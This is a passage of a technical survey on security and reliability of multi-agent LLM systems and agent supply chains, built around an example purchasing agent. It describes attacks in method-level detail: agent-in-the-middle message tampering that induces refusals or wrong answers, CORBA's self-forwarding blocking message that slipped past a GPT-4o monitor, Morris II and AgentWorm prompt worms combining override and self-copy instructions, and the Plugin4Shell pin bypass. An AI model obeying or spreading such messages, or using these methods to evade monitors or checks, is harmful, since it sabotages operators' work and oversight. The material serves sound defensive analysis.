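The agents could sometimes get the lost information again. In the website administration tasks, sequential and hierarchical groups still succeeded in 35% to 76% of matched runs after losing a page of results, because the worker often read another page later. They never succeeded after losing the final handover, because the worker had already finished browsing. A freight agent that withholds an early quote may therefore do less damage than one that withholds the booking confirmation an hour before the supplier's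 price lock expires.

As with tools, a missing reply is easier to notice than an incomplete one. Among the failures with full detection records, 76.2% of those that followed a message with missing content went unnoticed at the time of the fault, compared with none of those that followed a missed deadline or a lost handover.

The size of the losses depends partly on how the researchers defined success. Some tasks required the supporting evidence to arrive as well as the right answer, so a group could answer correctly and still fail. The flat groups also had an extra path that the injected faults usually didn't reach. An attacker might remove that advantage. For example, a malicious freight agent could withhold its answer from everyone. In a follow-up test, altering evidence on the main path alone caused no failures in 18 flat runs, but all 18 failed when the same alteration reached both paths.

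Another 2026 framework, MAS-FIRE by Jia, Deng and colleagues, injects faults into groups of agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues say it covers message faults as part of a broader set of failures, while their own work focuses on messages.

### Returning false work

A peer can also do the job badly on purpose. Huang and colleagues tested this in six existing systems, most of them with two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The agents wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged the quality of other models' answers. In each test, the researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. The baseline was the same system without a faulty agent.

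Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear groups, 10.5% in flat ones and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical groups, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. Performance dropped most on coding tasks. In Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 76.2% to 40.9% when the researchers inserted errors into the coder's messages.

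Hierarchical groups did best in Huang and colleagues' study but about as badly as sequential ones in the newer experiment. The two studies used the same names for different arrangements. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, the agent at the top usually saw several answers to the same problem and could reject a bad one, while the supervisor in the newer experiment had only one worker to rely on. "Flat" meant that all the agents talked to each other in the older study, but only that one extra path existed in the newer one. The results seem to depend on whether the deciding agent has a second source, which readers can't tell from the label alone.

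False work occasionally improved the result. When one agent made an obvious mistake, another sometimes asked it to check its work, and the correction also fixed an existing error. An attacker would therefore avoid obvious mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that groups of language-model agents cope fairly well with dishonest members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested such groups with Byzantine faults, in which a participant behaves arbitrarily and may tell different participants different things. The groups were more reliable than groups of traditional agents across several topologies, but they could still perform much worse with faults than without them.

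### Altering messages in transit

An attacker between two honest agents can change what one of them reads. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker chooses one victim in the group and intercepts the messages sent to it. A separate language model reads each message, judges how well its last instruction worked, and writes a new instruction. The victim's replies then mislead the rest of the group. The attacker knows the task but not which models the group uses or how its members are connected.

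One of the attacker's goals was to make the whole group refuse to help. The tests used GPT-4o agents on two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with science questions and programming exercises:

| Topology | Agents | Share of tasks that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 84.5% to 99.3% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 74.8% to 97.1% |
| Tree | 6 | 69.5% to 93.7% |
| Random links | 4 | 63.8% to 96.3% |

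He, Lin and colleagues report no baseline, not even the refusal rate without an attack. GPT-4o would rarely refuse an ordinary biology question or programming exercise, so the attack probably caused most of these refusals. Without a simpler attack for comparison, it is harder to tell whether the attacker needed such an elaborate method or could have done as well with one crude false message.

Getting the group to give a specific wrong answer was harder. In a fully connected AutoGen group answering biology questions, this worked 43.9% of the time when the victim spoke second and 95.3% when it spoke third and last, with no other agent left to object before a judge summed up the discussion.

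The researchers also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company, and tried to insert an unwanted function into the finished program. MetaGPT, a chain with no step for checking or correction, included it in at least 75% of cases whichever agent the attacker chose. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which leaves the early roles little room to pass on an unrelated request.

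*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) trains a model to plan such tampering over many rounds. It argues that messages between agents often lack strong authentication and protection against changes, which is a fair description of many research frameworks. A2A agents, however, communicate over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that ordinary websites use, so a stranger on the network would struggle to alter a freight quote. The attacker would more likely need to control a server that relays the messages or the freight agent itself.

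### Messages that block agents and spread

Unlike the other attacks, a contagious message can also stop agents that need nothing from the compromised peer. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a message containing a request to keep responding with the same message and to send it to every reachable agent. An agent that complies stops doing useful work and becomes a new source of the message. The request is hard for a safety filter to recognise because it contains nothing obviously harmful.

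In the researchers' notation, a blocked agent's response R is equivalent to the prompt P it received. The response goes back to the agent, which keeps it blocked, and to its neighbours, which then receive the same prompt. If every agent complies, the message eventually blocks every agent connected to the first victim, directly or through other agents.

### How far a message gets among six agents

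Suppose the purchasing agent works with five others, including the freight agent, and an attacker makes the freight agent send a contagious message, which each affected agent passes on to its neighbours every round. If every transfer succeeds, the time the message takes to reach all six agents depends only on how they are connected.

In a chain with the freight agent at one end, the message moves one place per round and takes five rounds to reach the last agent. In a star, the purchasing agent is in the centre and the others exchange messages only with it. The message reaches the centre in the first round and the remaining four agents in the second. If all six can message each other, it reaches every agent in one round.

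The number of rounds also depends on where the message starts. It takes only three rounds from the third place in the chain, and one from the centre of the star.

Now suppose that each transfer succeeds half the time, and that an affected agent tries each neighbour only once. To cross the whole chain, the message must succeed five times in a row:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5^5, or about 3%.

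| Topology | Rounds to reach all if every transfer succeeds | Average number of other agents reached at 50% | Chance of reaching all at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, from one end | 5 | 1.0 | 3% |
| Star, from the edge | 2 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 4.6 | 81% |

The star has the same 3% chance as the chain because it also has five links, all of which must work. The fully connected group has 15 links, so an agent that doesn't get the message from one neighbour will probably get it from another.

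The result is very different if affected agents try again every round. Each link in the chain then takes two rounds on average, and the message reaches the far end after an average of ten. It fails only if someone interrupts it, so the instruction to keep repeating the message matters as much as the instruction to forward it.

### What CORBA achieved

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen and Camel with four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They measured the share of agents that ended up blocked and how many turns that share took to peak. The baseline was a loop instruction adapted from *Breaking Agents*, with a request to make other agents loop too.

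| Topology | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the baseline | Turns to CORBA's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92% to 98% | 72% to 82% | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| Cycle | 85% to 98% | 47% to 57% | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Chain | 78% to 88% | 43% to 45% | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| Tree | 57% to 92% | 37% to 52% | 4.9 to 7.6 |
| Random links | 67% to 75% | 32% to 57% | 5.8 to 6.3 |

CORBA blocked more agents than the baseline did with every model in all of these topologies. As in the six-agent example, the message spread faster through a star than along a chain. In another test, six agents chatted freely without a shared task, and the attack blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

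CORBA's advantage over the baseline was much less consistent when every agent could see every message. Across groups of three, five and ten agents, the baseline matched or beat CORBA in 10 of 24 comparisons, including all of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copying a message matters less when every agent can already read it, so this result fits the proposed mechanism, but it also means that CORBA's design adds little in some groups.

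GPT-4o, acting as a safety monitor, caught less than a quarter of the attacks. It checked for harmful content rather than repetition, as did the two judge models that missed most of the false-progress attacks.

The experiment measured how many agents were blocked, not how much work went unfinished. A group of ten could lose four agents and still complete a task that needed only the other six, or it could lose one and fail. All four models are also old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

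### Messages that copy themselves between systems

The best-known self-copying message, Morris II, dates from 2024 and was built to steal data. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when they write a reply. Morris II combined an instruction meant to override the assistant's own, an instruction to copy the message into the reply, and a harmful task. Each reply could then carry the message to the next assistant without anyone clicking on anything.

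*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five replies compromised a new assistant. Over 20 successive transfers, the text kept copying itself and doing its task almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If 64% is the share that survived all 20 transfers, each transfer succeeded about 98% of the time, far above the 50% in the six-agent example.

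Morris II shows that such a message can work in a controlled setting, but the study did not observe a worm in the wild. The harmful task could also have been to make the assistant stop answering. Because an assistant that stops answering can't pass the message on, a disruptive version would have to copy itself first, as CORBA's message does.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the idea to the personal assistant OpenClaw. It argues that earlier attacks worked only in simplified systems and stopped once the poisoned message dropped out of the assistant's retrieved text. Its own attack exploits the way OpenClaw runs, so the infection persists and spreads between installations. The paper's claim that earlier attacks managed only a single transfer seems too strong given Morris II's 20-transfer test, but its use of real, widely available software is a significant step.

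### Whether the group or its members fail

These failures can look like a property of the group, since each agent may only be following a reasonable request from another. Some of the evidence supports this. In 1,408 matched cases, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

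Huang and colleagues left the faulty agent in the group, but told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct messages. With inserted errors, Self-collaboration's score rose from 40.9% to 73.8%, close to the 76.2% it achieved without a faulty agent. Nobody could have predicted either result by testing the faulty coder alone.

Other results depend heavily on which model the agents run. When ten AutoGen agents could see all messages, CORBA blocked 79% of them when they ran GPT-4o-mini but only 30% when they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents were connected the same way in both cases, so the difference came from how the models responded. He, Lin and colleagues also found that groups resisted altered messages better when their agents used stronger models. An operator could find some of these weaknesses by testing a single agent, for example by checking whether it repeats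 and forwards any message containing an instruction to do so.

The claim is therefore only partly right. A contagious message spreads only if agents obey it, and a false result has an effect only if an agent accepts it. The topology determines how many others are affected and whether they have another source of information. Extra links gave the flat groups a way around a lost message, but in the six-agent example they raised the chance of a contagious message reaching every agent from 3% to 81%.

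Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory groups of agents. The main exception is the crawl of agent cards, which examined deployed agents' descriptions of themselves, not what they do to each other. AgentWorm targets real software, but it is a research attack. The experiments on 2026 models used realistic tasks but tested accidental faults rather than attacks.

Laboratory experiments probably also exaggerate contagion, because in most of them one research team built the whole group and ran every member on the same model, so a message that fooled one agent was likely to fool the next. In a commercial group, the purchasing agent and the freight agent may run on different models with different instructions. A single agent that refuses to forward the message protects every agent after it in a chain, but it protects only itself in a fully connected group, where the others can still reach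 one another directly.

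## Checking dependencies before and after they are connected

An operator can keep out some hostile dependencies by checking them before an agent uses them, and catch others by checking again when they change. The main controls are as follows:

| Control | What it checks | Who checks, and when | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which components the agent can use | Operator, before connection and at intervals | Whether those components are safe |
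| Publisher identity | Who controls an account or web address | Registry at registration, operator before approval | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Signature | Whether the holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Installing program, at each installation | What the file does |
| Pinning | Whether the file is the version the operator approved | Installing program, at each installation or update | Whether that version was safe |
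| Registry review | Whether a submission looks legitimate | Registry staff or volunteers, usually at submission | Later changes and outside content |
| Automated scanning | Whether code or text shows signs of an attack | Registry or operator, at submission and sometimes later | New methods and plausible instructions |
| Renewed approval | Whether a description or code has changed | Host detects the change, then a person decides | Changes in behaviour that alter neither |

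### Inventories

An inventory for the purchasing agent would record the owner, address, version and permissions of each of its four outside services. The inventory becomes an allowlist when the host refuses to connect to any service not on it. Help Net Security reports that Noma Security recommends allowlists and prefers narrow tools to broad ones. Noma also says that a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. That figure is hard to interpret because the most common risk Noma found was the ability to change data, which many useful tools need.

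One inventory entry can hide several components. GitHub (2026) says that plugins for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, can bundle MCP servers, other agents, skills and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes malware that added hooks to Claude Code's settings, where they could remain even after the user removed the infected package.

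A list of libraries also omits the software that runs them. In November 2026, researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the program that runs Java code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that dependency scanners won't find the flaw because it isn't in a library, and that operators have to replace the program everywhere they use it.

The hardest dependencies to list are those an agent finds during a task. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt for AI models to read. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies. On 120 of them, about 2%, llms.txt pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server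 when run, and the server received a response within an hour. An allowlist would have blocked those packages, but it would also interrupt any task that needed a new package.

### What a signature proves

A registry can check that a publisher controls a particular account or web domain. A signature then ties a file to a key:

1. The publisher computes the file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
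2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key.
3. The installing program recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer is honest or the code is safe. If a criminal set up a tax software firm and signed a plugin that stole passwords, the signature would still be valid.

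Attackers can also publish under someone else's name. According to *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* (Jacobs, 2026), the criminal group TeamPCP steals developers' credentials and uses them to release altered updates, sometimes as the legitimate maintainer. The security company Socket estimates that the group has tampered with more than 500 tools and packages. Signatures help against this only if the thief can't use the signing key. If the maintainer's build system signs every release automatically, a stolen login may be enough to get an altered update signed.

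A company's own packages can be dangerous too. Trent summarises an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026, in which a worm spread through about 100 of a software provider's internal repositories. The attack also poisoned a package in the provider's namespace, the part of a registry reserved for its software. A rule that trusted everything in that namespace would have allowed the package.

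Identity checks make attacks harder because an impostor has to break into a real account or build a reputation under a new name. But Ox Security's survey found no identifiable owner for many MCP servers, so an operator may have nobody to check.

### Pinning, and what it cannot fix

With pinning, the operator trusts one version of a component instead of trusting everything its publisher releases. If f₀ is the file the operator reviewed and h is the hash function, the installing program stores h(f₀) and accepts a new file f only if

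h(f) = h(f₀).

Someone who steals the publisher's account can release a new version but can't pass it off as the old one. The operator still has to review f₀ properly, because if it is malicious, pinning it only ensures that the agent keeps using it.

Pins also fail if an agent rewrites them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes a coding agent that tries to fix a failed build by regenerating its lockfile, the file that records pinned versions. This may replace a pinned version with a new release that contains a backdoor.

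A hash of a local package can't detect changes to code that runs elsewhere. Suppose the tax plugin is a small package that sends each calculation to the tax firm's servers. The manufacturer can pin the package, but the firm, or anyone who has broken into its servers, can change the code there at any time. The manufacturer receives only the replies, and it can't pin those because the tax varies with the order.

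Attackers exploited this weakness on ordinary websites in November 2026. Optimizely, which helps companies test different versions of their web pages, hosts scripts that its customers' pages load. Hackaday reports that the security researcher Scott Helme found malicious code in 188 of these scripts, belonging to 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC. The code led to a payload that copied payment card numbers and replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's. Customers could not have detected the change by hashing the files on their own servers, because it was on Optimizely's side.

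### Plugin4Shell

Pinning also fails if the installing program never compares the hashes. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes this flaw in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces for these agents pin each plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one snapshot of code in the version-control system Git. In three of the agents, the attack works as follows:

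1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the hash of the approved snapshot.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, a named line of development, and gives it that hash as its name. The attacker puts different code on the branch and makes it the default.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a branch and a snapshot that match, and chooses the branch.
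4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the approved version.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw. It fetched the correct snapshot but then looked it up under a standard Git label, which an attacker could also use as a branch name. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks the hash of the snapshot it actually has and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

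AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a user who already has the plugin doesn't need to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026). When the marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, the agent repeats the faulty lookup and can replace a harmless plugin with a malicious one.

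The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by writing the plugin or by taking it over. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the branch trick works only on other hosts, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. AIR says it had previously found 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Its claim that the two findings together prove the whole chain of attack goes further than the evidence, because the number of hijacked skills doesn't show how many were on hosts where the trick works. AIR's working exploits for all four agents are good evidence that the flaw was real, but Help Net Security mentions no attack that used it.

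AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Response | Status in late September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
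| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said its platform blocks branch names that imitate hashes | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the retired product | No fix planned |

OpenAI's change log describes the Codex fix, but Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 don't mention the flaw, so the only evidence for the Claude Code fix is AIR's account, which says Anthropic confirmed it. As of 18 September, none of the vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking vulnerabilities. An operator who waited for an advisory before updating could have remained exposed for months after the Claude Code fix.

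GitHub's response only partly addresses the problem. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' objection that Copilot also accepts repositories on other hosts. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation describes pinned plugins as immune to branch changes, but this isn't true on a host that allows hash-like names. The release notes in *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* list support for pinning a plugin to an exact commit, but they don't mention a check that the agent received that commit.

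Google directs Gemini CLI users to Antigravity, a newer agent without the pinning system that the attack exploits. Antigravity therefore avoids this flaw, but its users also lack the protection of a working pin.

AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent does the lookup. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not fix Gemini CLI's variant of the problem. AIR sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected, so it benefits from doubts about other marketplaces. Its technical argument is still sound, since only the agent can check what arrived on the user's machine.

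### Registry review and waiting periods

Registry reviewers usually check a component when its publisher submits it. They can reject a misleading name or an unnecessary permission request, but may miss a false address, as happened with AIR's test skill. Registries can also remove a component later. In May 2026, someone added a backdoor to Nx Console, a code editor extension with 2.2 million installs. ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension* reports that one marketplace removed the malicious version within 18 minutes and another within 36.

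Those responses were fast, but a developer who updated during that time could still have lost credentials. The security company Aikido recommends a minimum age for packages and extensions, so that others have time to find problems first. A one-day wait would have kept out the bad Nx Console release and the PyPI packages that researchers caught within two hours in July, but not the skills.sh attack, which lasted three weeks before Zenity found it.

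Waiting also delays security fixes. A company that held back every update for a week would have been exposed to Plugin4Shell for an extra week. It could exempt urgent fixes, but an attacker could then label a malicious update as urgent.

### How much to trust a scanner

Scanners search code and text for signs of an attack. They can miss a malicious component or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Scanners missed both AIR's fake skill and the tools in *OverServe*, but the researchers designed those attacks so that the submitted files looked legitimate. The tests therefore don't show how often scanners miss ordinary malware. Trent says that traditional scanners often miss instructions written in prose, but doesn't give a rate.

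The value of an alarm depends on how common malicious components are. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16%. Suppose a scanner detects 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 skills with 157 malicious ones, it would raise:

- 0.99 × 157 ≈ 155 correct alarms
- 0.01 × 99,843 ≈ 998 false alarms

Only about 13% of the alarms would be correct. If 17% of the skills were malicious, as Bitdefender estimated for ClawHub's first weeks, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. An error rate measured on one marketplace is therefore weak evidence of how useful the alarms will be on another.

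A high detection rate can also be misleading if many of the samples are alike. One attacker, who reused a template to imitate well-known brands, was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills. A scanner that recognised the template would catch most of the sample but might miss attacks by anyone else.

The number of skills counted as bad also depends on the definition. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* study found critical issues, which included exposed passwords as well as malware, in roughly 13.4% of the skills it examined. An operator should fix both, but a password that an author exposed by accident isn't evidence of an attack.

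Malicious code can compromise a scanner that runs it. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's evaluation was a security company's scanner, according to Trent, and the package sent out the scanner's credentials. Operators should therefore scan components in an isolated environment that contains no real credentials.

### Asking for approval again

An operator can set the host to store a hash of each tool's description and code when someone approves the tool. If either changes, the host blocks the tool until a person has reviewed the difference. The MCP specification cannot enforce this rule, so the host has to.

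This partly works for remote services, because the host receives a tool's description even when it can't see the code. The manufacturer would get a warning if a request for payment credentials appeared in the tax plugin's description, but not if the plugin started returning a false tax rate while its description stayed the same.

Approval also depends on the original version being safe. Most of the malicious components in Ox Security's survey were apparently malicious from the start, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that this left no clean version to compare against. If requests are frequent, people may approve them without reading them. Showing only the changed lines would make careful review more realistic.

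Skills need closer review before approval than MCP tools because their effects are harder to trace. According to Noma, as reported by Help Net Security, an operator can record what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back. A skill instead affects the model's reasoning, so if the agent later deletes a file, the operator can only guess which instruction caused it.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP's lists are advice with no legal force. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications has scenarios involving packages, plugins or registries in all ten categories. These scenarios include an MCP server whose name is one character away from a popular server's, and a false agent card that attracts sensitive requests. According to Trent, OWASP's separate Agentic Skills Top 10 treats malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical risks. That list also includes excessive permissions, weak isolation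 and untrusted instructions from outside the skill. AIR's test skill worked through such outside instructions.

Noma builds on an earlier OWASP entry about agents with too much power. Noma assumes that some hostile components will pass every check, so it also recommends limiting what an agent can do once connected. A person should approve irreversible actions, and the agent's credentials should expire and cover only what the current user can access. For the pump order, the purchasing agent could get quotes on its own but would need a buyer's approval to pay.

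### The tax plugin against each control

The table shows how the controls affect the routes into the tax plugin described earlier, as well as an attack on the tax firm's servers. Its entries depend on three assumptions: the manufacturer installs a small package that sends calculations to those servers, the host enforces an allowlist, and the host checks every pin against the files it receives. Controls with similar effects share a column.

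| Route | Allowlist | Identity and signature | Pinning | Review and scanning | Renewed approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register an invented name | Stopped | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder | Unaffected | The name isn't on the list. Without a list, an unknown publisher might arouse suspicion, but there is no approved version to compare. |
| Win selection | Stopped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Made harder | Unaffected | The agent can't choose an unlisted rival. The rival can sign honestly in its own name, though a reviewer might reject its claims. |
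| Take over the publisher | Unaffected | Made harder | Stopped | Made harder | Made harder | The attacker may also need the signing key. The pin blocks the false update until someone at the manufacturer approves it. |
| Compromise a component's components | Unaffected | Unaffected | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | The tax firm may sign a plugin that contains the altered rounding library. Pins and change checks help only if they cover that library too. |
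| Change outside content after approval | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Made harder | Unaffected | The setup page changes but the plugin's files don't. A reviewer could refuse any plugin that takes instructions from an outside page. |
| Misuse permissions or arguments | Made harder | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | The plugin and its code are genuine. An inventory that records permissions helps the manufacturer remove access to payment credentials. |
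| Alter the tax firm's servers | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | The manufacturer's approved package stays the same while the servers return another country's tax rate. |

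## Keeping a workflow running when a dependency fails

Since checks on a dependency can miss an attack, the operator also needs controls that act while the order is in progress. A failing call meets them in roughly this order:

| Control | Outcome it addresses | Example in the pump order | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Stall | The host stops waiting for the freight agent | Reply "in progress" before each limit expires |
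| Limited retry | Stop, if the fault is brief | The host repeats a dropped price request | Fail every attempt |
| Circuit breaker | Inflated cost, stall | The host stops calling a broken tax plugin | Return false data without an error |
| Alternative tool | Stop | The agent uses a second tax plugin | Supply the alternative |
| Independent check | Corrupted result | The host looks for the payment in the bank's records | Falsify any record they control |
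| Saved progress | Stop, inflated cost | The order resumes after the freight booking | Get a false value saved |
| Handover to a person | Stop or stall that software can't resolve | The buyer phones the freight company | Cause more handovers than people can handle |

### Timeouts and retries

A timeout limits how long the host waits for a reply and turns a stall into an error that the agent can act on. The operator needs one limit for each call and another for the whole task, because a freight agent that keeps promptly answering "in progress" can stall the task without exceeding the limit on any single call. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 120 seconds for each tool call and 2,100 seconds for each task. For the pump order, the overall limit should expire while the price lock is still valid and the buyer still has time to find another freight company.

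The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* treats retries and backoff as essential alongside timeouts. Backoff means waiting longer before each new attempt, for example 1, 2 and then 4 seconds. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that thousands of clients that failed together don't all retry at once.

Retries suit rare or brief faults. Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* warns that they can make an overload worse. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how an overload spreads. When one overloaded copy of a service fails, its work moves to the remaining copies, which makes them more likely to fail too. An attacker who floods the freight company's servers would therefore benefit if every customer's agent kept retrying.

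### How retries multiply

Suppose three layers of software handle a call to the payment API: the agent framework, the payment tool, and the client library inside that tool. Each makes up to four attempts. Every attempt by the framework can trigger four by the tool, and each of those can trigger four by the library, so the API may receive

4 × 4 × 4 = 4³ = 64 calls.

If the only time limit is the library's, and each attempt takes 30 seconds to time out, the agent waits 32 minutes for a single tool call, plus any delays between attempts. If the model then requests the tool again, the count starts over.

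AWS recommends retrying at only one layer, which would reduce the 64 calls to four and the wait to about two minutes. This is hard because the layers often come from different suppliers. Woo and colleagues mention a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times, and AWS documents client libraries that retry by default. An operator who uses both could end up with two layers of retries without writing any retry code.

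### Circuit breakers and alternative tools

A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service instead of repeating them. In an example from IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, it cuts off a service when more than 10% of requests fail. According to the article, a circuit breaker makes the system harder to test because it gives the system two modes of behaviour. It can also slow recovery because it blocks all traffic even if the service could handle some of it.

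An attacker could exploit that second drawback. If all of the manufacturer's agents shared this breaker, someone who made 11% of their freight requests fail could block the other 89%.

The breaker limits the time and money an agent spends on a broken tax plugin, but the order still needs a tax figure. A second plugin can supply it if that plugin doesn't depend on the same tax firm's servers. The operator should approve the substitute in advance. If the agent has to search for a substitute during an outage, an attacker could disable the legitimate plugin and advertise a malicious replacement.

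### A payment that times out after it has gone through

At the correct price, the manufacturer owes $88,900: $80,000 for the pumps, $8,000 in tax and $900 for freight. Suppose the payment API collects the money at call 8, but its reply never arrives. If the agent repeats the call, the manufacturer could pay another $88,900.

An idempotent action has the same effect whether the agent requests it once or several times. Looking up a price is naturally idempotent. A payment can be made idempotent with a key that identifies it:

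1. The host creates a key for the payment and saves it.
2. The payment API collects the money and stores the key with the result, but the reply gets lost.
3. The host's time limit expires, and it repeats the request with the same key.
4. The API recognises the key and returns the first result without collecting again.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as

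k = hash(agent, type of action, details of the action, time period).

With this formula, a retry gets a new key if the agent changes the details after a timeout, as agents often do, or if the retry falls just inside the next time period. A key tied to the supplier's quote number would avoid both problems.

If the API doesn't support keys, the host can check whether the payment exists before trying again. The same paper notes that this leaves a small gap, since the first request may still be in progress when the check finds nothing.

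*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured how often agents repeat an action when its confirmation gets lost. Frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. Automatic retries by the client software reduced the share of episodes in which the action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. When software attached an idempotency key to every write, that share rose to 99%.

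Automatic retries are dangerous because they happen before the model can check anything. AWS's libraries, for example, retry when they send a request and get no response, which is the situation in the payment example. A payment library with the same default could pay twice before the agent learned of a problem.

### Why preventing duplicates is not enough

An idempotency key prevents the second payment, but the agent can't use it to determine whether the first one went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the difference with a program that carries out an agent's tool calls. The full version saves a record of each action before sending it, attaches an idempotency key, and after a fault queries the target system to find out what happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation.

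The tests replayed 96 saved model responses, so differences between versions could not come from the model's choices. The target system kept its own log of what had actually happened. These are the Linux results for trials in which the reply arrived late or not at all:

| Version | Repeated the action | Left the outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
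| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The middle row shows the main finding. Without reconciliation, the program never repeated an action, but it also never found out whether the action had succeeded. An agent in that position can't safely tell the buyer that the pumps are paid for.

In all 34 trials where the simpler versions did not repeat the action, the action was a status change that the target accepts only from a particular earlier status. The second request failed because the first had already changed the status. A payment API could offer similar protection by rejecting a second attempt to collect against the same authorisation number.

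In a separate test, Xu removed the saved record of actions and three related features. The program then recovered in 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300.

The full version handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also does not mark an action complete until it has saved evidence of it, so faults in saving that evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. That is reasonable for an $88,900 payment but excessive for a price lookup.

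The trials in the table reuse 12 constructed cases, so the evidence is narrower than the number of trials would indicate. Xu designed those cases after seeing the results of the first experiment. The simpler versions had no recovery procedure, so they could not recover. The comparison with and without reconciliation is more informative because it changes only one feature.

The target system in these tests also returned accurate information. If an attacker controlled the payment API, the manufacturer would have to check with its bank instead.

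### Saved progress and handover

If the purchasing agent crashes after call 6 and restarts from the beginning, it may book a second truck. To prevent this, the host can save the quote number, the tax and the freight booking as the agent obtains them. The host should also save how each one was checked, since a false tax rate would otherwise still be used after the restart. Some saved facts expire, so the agent has to confirm the price lock is still valid when it resumes the order.

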